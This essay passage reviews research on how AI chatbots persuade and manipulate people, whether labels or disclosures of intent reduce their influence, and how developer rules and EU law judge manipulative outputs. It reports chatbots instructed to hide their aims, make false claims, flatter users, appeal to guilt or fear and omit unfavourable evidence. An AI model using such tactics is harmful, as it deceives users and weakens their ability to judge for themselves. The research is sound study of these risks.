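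People rarely give formal consent before they let others influence their feelings. Someone who buys a ticket for a tragedy expects it to make her cry, and she can walk out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship, which vary. Sarah Buss goes further and argues that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves it and may even require it. One reply to Buss, also described in the encyclopedia, is that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would consent to aren't the wrongful ones.

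That reply makes consent more important than openness, but it depends on what people would agree to, and persuaders tend to overestimate that. The father may well believe that his daughter would thank him if she thought about it. He could ask her, perhaps in October, whether she minds him going on about the telephone, though she might say she does.

People can also consent to pressure in advance. The same encyclopedia entry describes a case in which Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems justified, though it would have been better to persuade her without manipulation. If Tonya had asked him a month earlier to keep her from going back by any means short of force, including guilt, there would be much less to object to. But if she then told him to stop, it is hard to say what he should do, because she may be withdrawing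 her consent or giving in to the temptation she asked him to fight.

Consent covers only the person who gives it. Guilt often leads people to apologise, and Sezer and colleagues' participants were thinking about people they had actually hurt. Someone who takes a pill to feel less guilty can consent to the treatment, but the friend she hurt hasn't, and he may still be waiting for an apology.

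## What happens when people are told that an AI is trying to persuade them

The voter's chatbot announces that it will argue for a Yes vote, then gives her facts about the congestion charge rather than pleading with her or making her feel guilty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran large experiments on chatbots that persuade with facts, and several tested whether a notice weakens the effect. Some notices roughly halved it, and others made no detectable difference.

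### How chatbots persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for the statement using one of eight strategies.

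Models that supplied facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models that appealed to people's moral values did worse than both. Tailoring the argument to a person's views or background added less than half a point. Strategies that produced more checkable claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

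Many of the claims were false. The researchers had another model check them, and it rated 81 per cent as accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling the models to supply facts made some of the most persuasive ones less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better.

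Checking claims one at a time also misses what the model leaves out. A chatbot could score 100 per cent and still mislead people by omitting unfavourable evidence, like the persuader who flips a coin in private and shows only the heads.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. The chatbots moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. The chatbots also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person, and a chatbot raised about 21 pence more.

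Much of the chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast replies may leave people less chance to think of objections, which is how warned audiences seem to resist. The opinions didn't fade sooner, although that explanation might suggest they would. Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

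People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their sense of whether their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

### Labels that identify an AI

The simplest notice is a label identifying the message's author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies that people rarely discuss, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The results were precise enough that a difference of more than 2 points between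 the AI label and no label is unlikely.

In conversations, too, telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how much they are persuaded. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin, Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. It was about as persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or to a person. In their own experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put a prominent AI label on a card before the conversation and on a banner during it. People who saw the label moved 13.1 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 12.6 points for those who didn't.

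The label may have failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Of the participants who saw no label, 98 per cent said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and three in ten of them remembered a label that hadn't been there. But this doesn't explain Gallegos and colleagues' result. Only 31 per cent of their readers who saw no label thought an AI had written the argument, while 39 per cent thought a human had, so the AI label must have been new information to many people who saw it.

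A more likely explanation is that people don't learn an author's motive when they learn that it is an AI. The dishwasher customer discounts the salesman's praise because he works on commission. Knowing that he is human wouldn't help her judge it.

### Warnings about flattery

A notice can also warn people about a fault in a chatbot. Chatbots often flatter people and take their side, which is called sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

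Participants saw one of three banners above the conversation, or no banner. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with them and validate them "even when you are wrong". The third included both statements and added that such behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything measured. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it slightly less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But neither warning reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and make amends.

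The office worker would probably not be surprised, since she knows why her colleague compliments her on Fridays and enjoys it anyway. Participants who read the warnings likewise felt about as understood and validated by the chatbot as those who saw no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through such feelings, which a warning aimed at people's considered judgement doesn't change.

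The experiment doesn't show that the warnings were useless, though. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit, since the stronger warning may have lowered people's confidence in being right by up to 0.2 standard deviations. Everyone also talked to the same flattering chatbot, so we have to rely on earlier experiments to know how much influence there was to remove. And the banner mentioned only what the chatbot *might* do, so a reader could accept that chatbots flatter people and still think this one was right about her own quarrel.

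### Disclosing the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested an intent disclosure. Each of their 1,500 participants, all UK adults, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot used the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, so that a notice would have a persuasive effect to reduce. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

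About a third of participants saw no notice, a third saw the AI label, and a third saw both the label and the intent disclosure. The disclosure card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds. It explained that the chatbot had instructions to make people support a particular policy, or support it more if they already did. It also quoted those instructions and described the facts and expert opinions the chatbot would use. During the conversation, a banner repeated that "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

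| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Agreed that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Were aware of its attempt to persuade them (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Looked for flaws and counterarguments (1–7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Disagreed explicitly in the conversation | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

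(The ratings from 1 to 7 take account of how much people supported the policy beforehand.)

The intent disclosure cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The effect was 0.25 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the average effect of a forewarning in Wood and Quinn's analysis. People also seem to have resisted in the same way, by arguing back. They were not significantly angrier than people who saw only the label. They didn't leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

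We can't attribute the whole reduction to knowing the aim, because the card also revealed that the chatbot had instructions not to mention its aim during the conversation, which is a separate reason for suspicion. A customer may not mind that a salesman works on commission, but she will feel differently if she hears that his manager told him to keep quiet about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the aim, the method and the order to conceal as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed.

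Even without a disclosure, the other participants' average awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them was above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compares people who read a full account of what the chatbot was trying to do with people who mostly had some idea of it.

The ratings of manipulation seem to count against the view that manipulation must be hidden. If openness ended manipulation, people who knew more about the chatbot's aim should have found it less manipulative, but they found it more so. Defenders of the view could reasonably reply that these people recognised an attempt at manipulation that failed because the card revealed it. The chatbot was trying to hide its aim, and only people who read the card knew that. Their average rating was still below the midpoint of 4, so even people who had read about the chatbot's secret orders tended not to agree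 that it had tried to manipulate them.

People who read the disclosure also considered the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found similar reactions when they only described such outreach to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Participants judged openly persuasive outreach more harshly than informational outreach on nearly every measure, and outreach by an AI more harshly than outreach by a human. The experiment didn't measure whether the outreach would have changed their minds, but it suggests that a campaign has little to gain by volunteering that it aims to persuade.

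### Warnings that don't name a side

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants read that language models make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond giving accurate information. They also read that someone can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that its answers may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI had been told to argue for in their conversation.

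Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the one that named the side by 3.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to show that the two warnings work equally well, but a warning clearly didn't need to name the side to work. The warnings also didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI as a whole.

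These warnings didn't mention an order to conceal the aim, so a notice can halve a chatbot's influence without doing so. That makes it more plausible that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure would also have worked without mentioning such an order. Both notices halved the influence, but Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced it by only about 2 points on average, compared with nearly 7 for the intent disclosure. Their warnings also mentioned manipulation and bias, which may have put people on guard. Neither experiment tested a plain statement of the aim, such as the one on the voter's chatbot.

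It is puzzling that a general warning worked here when warnings about flattery did so little. One difference is that Orchinik and Rand's AI argued against people's existing opinions, except when those were close to neutral, so the warning gave people a reason to keep believing what they already did. In the flattery experiment, the chatbot told people they had been right, so the warning gave them a reason to doubt something they wanted to believe. If this explains the results, warnings protect people's existing opinions more than they improve their judgement.

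Some evidence goes against this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued for the same policy whether people supported or opposed it at the start, and the disclosure's effect on how much they argued back didn't clearly differ between the two groups. Another possibility is that people can discount a claim about housing policy more easily than a compliment.

Warning people about an AI's persuasion can reduce its influence without improving their judgement, as with warnings about human persuaders. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

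### Naming the tactics during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested something more intrusive than a card or a banner. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

For about half of the participants, a notice interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. Each later reply that used a manipulative tactic had a tag below it. Clicking the tag showed the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic (such as flattery), how it might affect the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. Beliefs in this group moved 3.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw only the chatbot.

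The largest reduction in any of these experiments, 78 per cent, came from a notice that arrived when the conversation was well under way. People challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages. More often they questioned its reasoning, asked for specifics or explained why the advice didn't suit them. In about 40 per cent of their messages they carried on without resistance.

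The chatbot chose a tactic before each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan, which no real interface would be able to do. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. The chatbot was also always pursuing a harmful aim, as the warnings said, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to the same tags on a chatbot that uses a little flattery to get someone to see a doctor.

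### Eight weeks of brief mentions

In all of these experiments, people set out to discuss the subject the chatbot was meant to influence them on. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve by quietly changing the instructions of an assistant people use for everyday tasks.

They built such an assistant, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states took part in the experiment. The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. After four weeks in which people got used to the assistant, the researchers divided them at random:

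- For 1,422 people, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against their view of basic income, but only when the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The researchers call this stealth persuasion.
- Another 632 people used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot set out to change their view. The researchers call this overt persuasion.
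- The remaining 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant and ended with a conversation about autumn.

| | Stealth | Overt |
|---|---|---|
| People who met an argument for the chatbot's side | 44% | Nearly all |
| Typical length of the sentences about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Time between argument and final survey | Up to eight weeks | Almost none |
| Effect on attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
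| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (may be chance) | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The two groups were exposed to very different amounts of persuasion, so this result doesn't show that open persuasion works ten times better than hidden persuasion. Although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. Some of those mentions didn't clearly argue for the assigned side, and the average participant had only 1.2 conversations that did.

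The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did encounter an argument was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt effect. But a sentence or two in a conversation about household bills is a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject, and its effect had time to fade. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, being in the stealth group had an effect of about 0.10, though this comparison is less reliable because recent openings weren't assigned at random. People whose earlier conversations suggested that the subject would come up often did get more arguments, but they were no more persuaded. An increase would be hard to detect with effects this small.

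"Overt" also describes how the chatbot argued. An experimenter can call a conversation overtly persuasive even if the chatbot never says that it wants to persuade anyone. Velez and colleagues describe a chatbot that challenged people's views at length, not one that declared its aim. Most people could no doubt tell what it was doing, so the influence was open in one sense, but they had to work it out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot held the same kind of conversation but was instructed to conceal its goal, and it moved people by more than 12 points when they saw no notice.

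Before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a test that comes closer to separating the effect of concealment from that of dose. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For some people, the assistant had instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and never to reveal this aim. For others, it gave a balanced account. The first group's attitudes ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

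When the assistant concealed its aim, it had about five times the effect of the stealth persuasion on basic income, presumably because people were discussing the subject it was trying to influence their views on. The effect was still only about half that of the overt conversation. We can't tell how much of that gap, if any, is due to concealment, because the topic was different, the comparison was with a balanced conversation instead of an unrelated one, and people didn't always answer the survey straight away.

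The instructions for this test also gave the assistant an unusually explicit rule for selecting evidence. It was to bring up benefits, not volunteer harms, and word its web searches to find favourable studies. Eight weeks later, people in the first group were still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. They had probably mistaken a one-sided sample of the research for a fair one, as the dishwasher customer does if she assumes the six good reviews are typical.

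The concealment wasn't perfect. In the main experiment, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. All participants had agreed beforehand to a study in which they might see persuasive information, so a company's real customers might notice less.

### The missing comparison

To find out how openness affects an AI's influence, researchers would have to give people the same messages under three conditions: the AI's aim stays hidden, someone else discloses it, or the AI declares it. None of these studies makes that comparison. Where people learned the aim, they learned it from the researchers' survey or from an interface that monitored the chatbot, not from the chatbot itself.

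The voter's chatbot discloses that it is trying to persuade, which could make it more effective. In Mills and Aronson's experiment, the attractive speaker was more persuasive when she admitted that she wanted to influence her audience. If a chatbot begins by stating its side, people might think it honest and trust its facts more than they should. It might equally lose half its influence, as the exposed chatbots did. People can also hold the operator to what the chatbot declared, but only if they know who the operator is.

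The comparison would partly answer Bělohrad's question of whether a persuader could still succeed after stating his real intention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that a chatbot keeps about half of its influence when someone else tells people what it intends and that it was ordered to keep that intention secret.

The disclosure would need neutral wording, such as "I will argue for a Yes vote", which states an aim without accusing anyone of bias or manipulation. People who hear about the aim from someone else should get an equally plain sentence. The messages should be fixed in advance, because a chatbot that has just declared its aim may argue differently. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and a language model trained on human writing might do something similar.

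It would also help to give some people a sound argument and others a misleading one, to see whether knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them makes people more discerning or only harder to persuade.

People should be free to leave as well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation, and few quit when they saw the card. But they were taking part in a study. A voter who learns from the first message that a chatbot is going to argue with her can close the window without reading its arguments.

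## How developers, researchers and regulators judge manipulative AI outputs

Developers, researchers and regulators need general rules because they have to judge AI replies to millions of people, whereas a voter who learns that a chatbot will argue for a Yes vote only has to decide how she will respond. Some of these rules are more lenient when a persuader is open about its aim, and others don't take openness into account.

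### Definitions written for AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, were worried about systems that learn to manipulate people although nobody designed them to. They went through earlier definitions of manipulation and found four elements in them:

- Incentives: influencing people would earn the system more reward during training.
- Intent: the system influences people as part of something like a plan, and not by accident.
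- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose a video site trains its recommender to maximise viewing time. The recommender can do this by finding videos that a viewer already likes, or by gradually turning her into someone who likes whatever keeps people watching. An engineer can check whether the system has an incentive to change her preferences by drawing a diagram of what affects what. The incentive exists if a path from the system's choices to its reward runs through her preferences, though the system may never learn to act on it.

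Carroll and colleagues write that covertness "seems likely to be a prerequisite" for manipulation. If someone knows about an influence, they count it as persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if she doesn't. Like Bělohrad and Ware, they would therefore have to call an open guilt trip coercion.

It is not entirely clear what has to be covert for an AI output to count as manipulative. People may not know how a system makes decisions, how a company trained it, or even that it is running. If not knowing how it makes decisions is enough, nearly every chatbot is covert, since even its own engineers can't fully explain its replies. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may say a system tried to change their behaviour just because someone asked them.

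Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. He gives the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which may influence buyers even if they know why she baked them. He also imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." The user can easily see that the assistant is trying to shame him. On Klenk's view, it manipulates him if it produces shame because shame works, regardless of whether he has anything to be ashamed of.

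The definition of manipulation matters because engineers will build systems to meet it. If manipulation is hidden influence, a disclaimer counts as a remedy. Klenk points out that a disclaimer may do nothing about other forms of manipulation. The health assistant, for example, could carry one and still shame people.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports the largest test so far designed to measure manipulation rather than persuasion in general. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

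Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers then divided them into three groups of about the same size. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and which was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of cards. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.)

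To find out how often the model manipulated people, the researchers had another language model look for eight cues in its replies about public policy:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups of people
- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making someone doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning others and appeals to guilt.

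| Subject | Compared with the cards | Effect of the instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Investments | Both versions changed more opinions and got more people to stake money | Strengthened more opinions, but reversed no more of them |
| Supplements | The version told to manipulate reversed more opinions; the other version strengthened fewer | Reversed more opinions |

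On public policy, the model manipulated more than three times as often when told to, but was not detectably more successful. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulation "propensity" and its success "efficacy", and conclude that a tester has to measure both. They count the attempt itself as a harm because it treats people badly even if it fails, as when a salesman tries to make every customer feel guilty but sells very little.

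People were less likely to change their opinions in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in conversations where it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The experiment can't show the effect of openness, because the model hid its goal in both versions. But under the list of cues, an appeal to guilt counts whether or not the person recognizes the tactic, so a chatbot that announced its guilt trips would score as badly as one that didn't.

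The list doesn't include leaving out evidence. The researchers had chosen the cards to favour one option, so selective evidence was part of the baseline, and the experiment measured what a conversation with the model added to that baseline. The measure of success counts every change of opinion, so it doesn't distinguish people who gave in to pressure from people who were persuaded by a good argument.

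### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) is more permissive. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should make the case for taxes. OpenAI comments that "most persuasion is permitted by request".

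OpenAI does not allow its models to pursue an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It does allow developers, the companies that build products on its models, to have agendas. In one example, a developer instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved answer begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction but generally allows this, though its usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception. The developer therefore mostly decides how open to be with users.

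OpenAI is stricter about feelings. When a user says that he is a little lonely tonight, the model may sympathise, but it may not reply that "talking to you makes me so happy". The objection is that this reply draws him closer to the model than he asked to be, even though nothing about it is hidden. A companion app that pleads with a user not to leave would presumably break the same rule, even if the plea were labelled.

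OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list protecting users' real-world ties among the rules that developers can't override. They also record two later revisions of the document, in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions and the limits of what models can do. The rules on persuasion have therefore probably stayed much the same.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

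The father who wants his daughter home for the New Year would pass this test if he felt no shame about making her feel guilty. The result depends on the persuader's conscience, because the only criterion is whether the persuader would mind explaining the influence, whereas Bělohrad's criterion is whether the influence would still work once explained.

That would be a serious fault in a definition, but Anthropic offers the test only as a warning sign, alongside other rules. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses, and may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The father's appeal is accurate, and his and his wife's loneliness is relevant to what their daughter should do. The problem is how much guilt he tries to make her feel. Someone applying Anthropic's rules to a guilt trip would have to decide how guilty the person ought to feel, and disclosure doesn't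 help them decide.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
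3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Lawmakers explained the purpose of these provisions in recitals, which guide courts but don't create obligations on their own. Recital 29 covers techniques that people don't consciously notice, as well as techniques that they notice but can still be deceived by, or can't control or resist. European lawmakers therefore agreed with the philosophers who think manipulation can be open, at least when the audience can't resist it.

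The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, in which the persuader is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. Openness therefore counts in a persuader's favour but isn't enough on its own.

In most cases of open pressure, the requirement of significant harm will matter more. The companion apps' guilt-inducing plea delayed people only briefly, so it would be hard to call it irresistible or significantly harmful. A plea that kept an isolated person paying for a companion for years might be different.

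Experiments can only partly settle such questions. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder effects than the Act requires, partly because researchers can't ethically cause people significant harm. A model could therefore do badly in their evaluation and still be legal.

Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to disclose the system's aim. In the experiments on disclosure, labelling an AI as such made little difference to its influence, while a notice explaining its aim roughly halved it. If lawmakers wanted to protect people from persuasion, they chose the less effective notice. The duty may still be worth having, because people ought to know when no human is vouching for what they are told.

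### Judging one reply

Suppose the chatbot that argues for the congestion charge sends the voter this message: "I'm an AI system, and I'm arguing for a Yes vote. When a city about the size of yours introduced a charge, traffic in the centre fell by a fifth within a year." Both sentences are true. But the report that the figure comes from also shows that four years after the charge began, most of the traffic had come back. The chatbot doesn't mention this, although it is the No campaign's best evidence.

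The table gives the likely verdicts. They are inferences, since nobody wrote these standards with this reply in mind.

| Standard | Is the reply acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Unclear: the voter knows the aim but not that the chatbot left out the later count |
| Klenk | Probably not: a reply meant to show her the reasons would have included the later count |
| The eight cues of Akbulut and colleagues | Yes: the reply contains none of them |
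| OpenAI | Yes, if the operator asked for a one-sided case; no, if the model took the side by itself |
| Anthropic's constitution | Doubtful: the chatbot declared its side, but a true figure leaves a false impression |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Almost certainly: one misleading figure is unlikely to cause significant harm |

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells her about real, recent crashes. They offer this as an example of manipulation by telling the truth, so they might well say the same about the traffic figure. But the voter knows why she is being told the figure, while the friend may not know why she is hearing about crashes.

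Anthropic's test is more useful here than it was for the father. The chatbot could easily say "I'm arguing for a Yes vote", but adding "and I'm not telling you that most of the traffic came back" would be much more awkward, because it would reveal what the chatbot had left out. Anthropic doesn't count openly arguing a side as lying, but whether that exception applies depends on whether the voter takes the figure as part of a performance or as a fact to rely on, and most people would probably rely on it.

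Under other rules in the AI Act, this chatbot is high-risk because it is intended to influence how people vote in a referendum. The operator therefore has duties such as documentation and human oversight, but could fulfil them conscientiously and still leave out the later count.

The verdicts might differ less if the voter asked about the evidence the chatbot left out. Suppose she writes, "Did the traffic stay down?", and the chatbot answers with another true fact, about faster buses. OpenAI's default rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, and only an explicit instruction can override it. An instruction to argue for Yes isn't obviously an instruction to dodge questions. Breakey excuses one-sided persuaders because their audience can look for the other side, but this voter asked the chatbot for it and didn't get an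 answer.

It seems reasonable to allow a declared advocate to leave things out of its opening case, but not to evade a direct question about them. But this rule protects only people who know what to ask. A voter who has never heard that traffic tends to return after such charges won't ask whether it did.

### What the model was trying to do

Several of these standards depend on why the chatbot left out the later count, and no one can tell that from the two sentences the voter reads. The operator may have told it to omit that count. The model may have learned in training that one-sided replies persuade more people. Or it may have found the first-year figure in a news story and never come across the later one.

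Carroll and colleagues discuss computer scientist Hal Ashton's definition of intent for AI systems, which is based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have written something else. Whether it benefits depends on what the operator rewards. Someone would have to examine how the model works to establish what it foresees, and Carroll and colleagues found no agreed method for this.

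Leaving intent out of the definition causes a different problem, because a system that tries out many kinds of reply will occasionally produce a harmful one by chance. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts this as manipulation would be too loose, since the system doesn't do it consistently.

Asking about people's intentions instead doesn't always help. Klenk describes automated tests in which software shows visitors several versions of a web page and adopts the one that sells most. Suppose the operator of the Yes chatbot tests replies this way, and those without the later count change more minds. The software drops the count, and nobody decides to mislead the voter. Klenk would still call this manipulation, because the operator let the software choose replies by their effect and didn't care whether the replies showed people good reasons. He also thinks one can judge a system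 by the function of its behavior, without attributing any attitude to it.

He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For the Yes chatbot, a tester could ask the same model a hundred times for a neutral briefing on congestion charges. If the later count appears in ninety of the briefings but in none of the replies to voters, ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission. The tester would still not know whether the omission came from the operator's instructions or the model's training, but the operator can disclose the instructions.

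The same test would count against any one-sided advocate, even an honest one. Klenk himself sees a danger that generative AI will turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would make the word "manipulative" useless for telling acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

Regulators also have to find manipulative replies among all the others. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, conclude that bans on manipulative AI will remain hard to enforce because automated detectors either miss rare cases or raise too many false alarms. For example, suppose 10 replies in 10,000 are manipulative, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. An inspector would then have to read about 109 flagged replies, about 100 of which are not manipulative.

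### Notices that manipulate

Hao Wang argued in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) that even an accurate notice can influence people, using credit scores as one example. When a company explains which habits raise a person's score, people start to adopt those habits. They may also come to see them as what a responsible person does, without asking whether the company should be setting the standard. Even if the explanation is true, it can serve the company's interests more than theirs.

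Klenk replied in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* (2023) that transparency can be manipulative, but he thought Wang had explained this badly by assuming that manipulators exploit people's vulnerabilities. Klenk again attributes the manipulation to indifference, here a company's indifference to whether its disclosures help people see what they have reason to do.

Klenk's account seems to fit the chatbot's notice better, since it is hard to say which vulnerability "I will argue for a Yes vote" exploits. Suppose the operator tests ten wordings of the notice and keeps the one that makes voters trust the traffic figures most. The notice is accurate, and voters may well think better of the chatbot for being so frank. But the operator chose the wording for its effect on them, as it might choose a flattering photograph for a leaflet. On Klenk's view this is manipulation, even though voters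 know the chatbot's aim from the notice.

Few of the other standards would classify the notice as manipulative. It contains none of the eight cues, and it is open in the way that the Commission's guidelines associate with lawful persuasion. Anthropic's test might classify it as manipulative if the operator would be embarrassed to admit how it chose the wording.

A regulator could avoid much of the problem by prescribing the wording of the notice, as governments do with health warnings on cigarette packs. The operator could then no longer word the notice to its advantage, but it could still decide what the chatbot says next.
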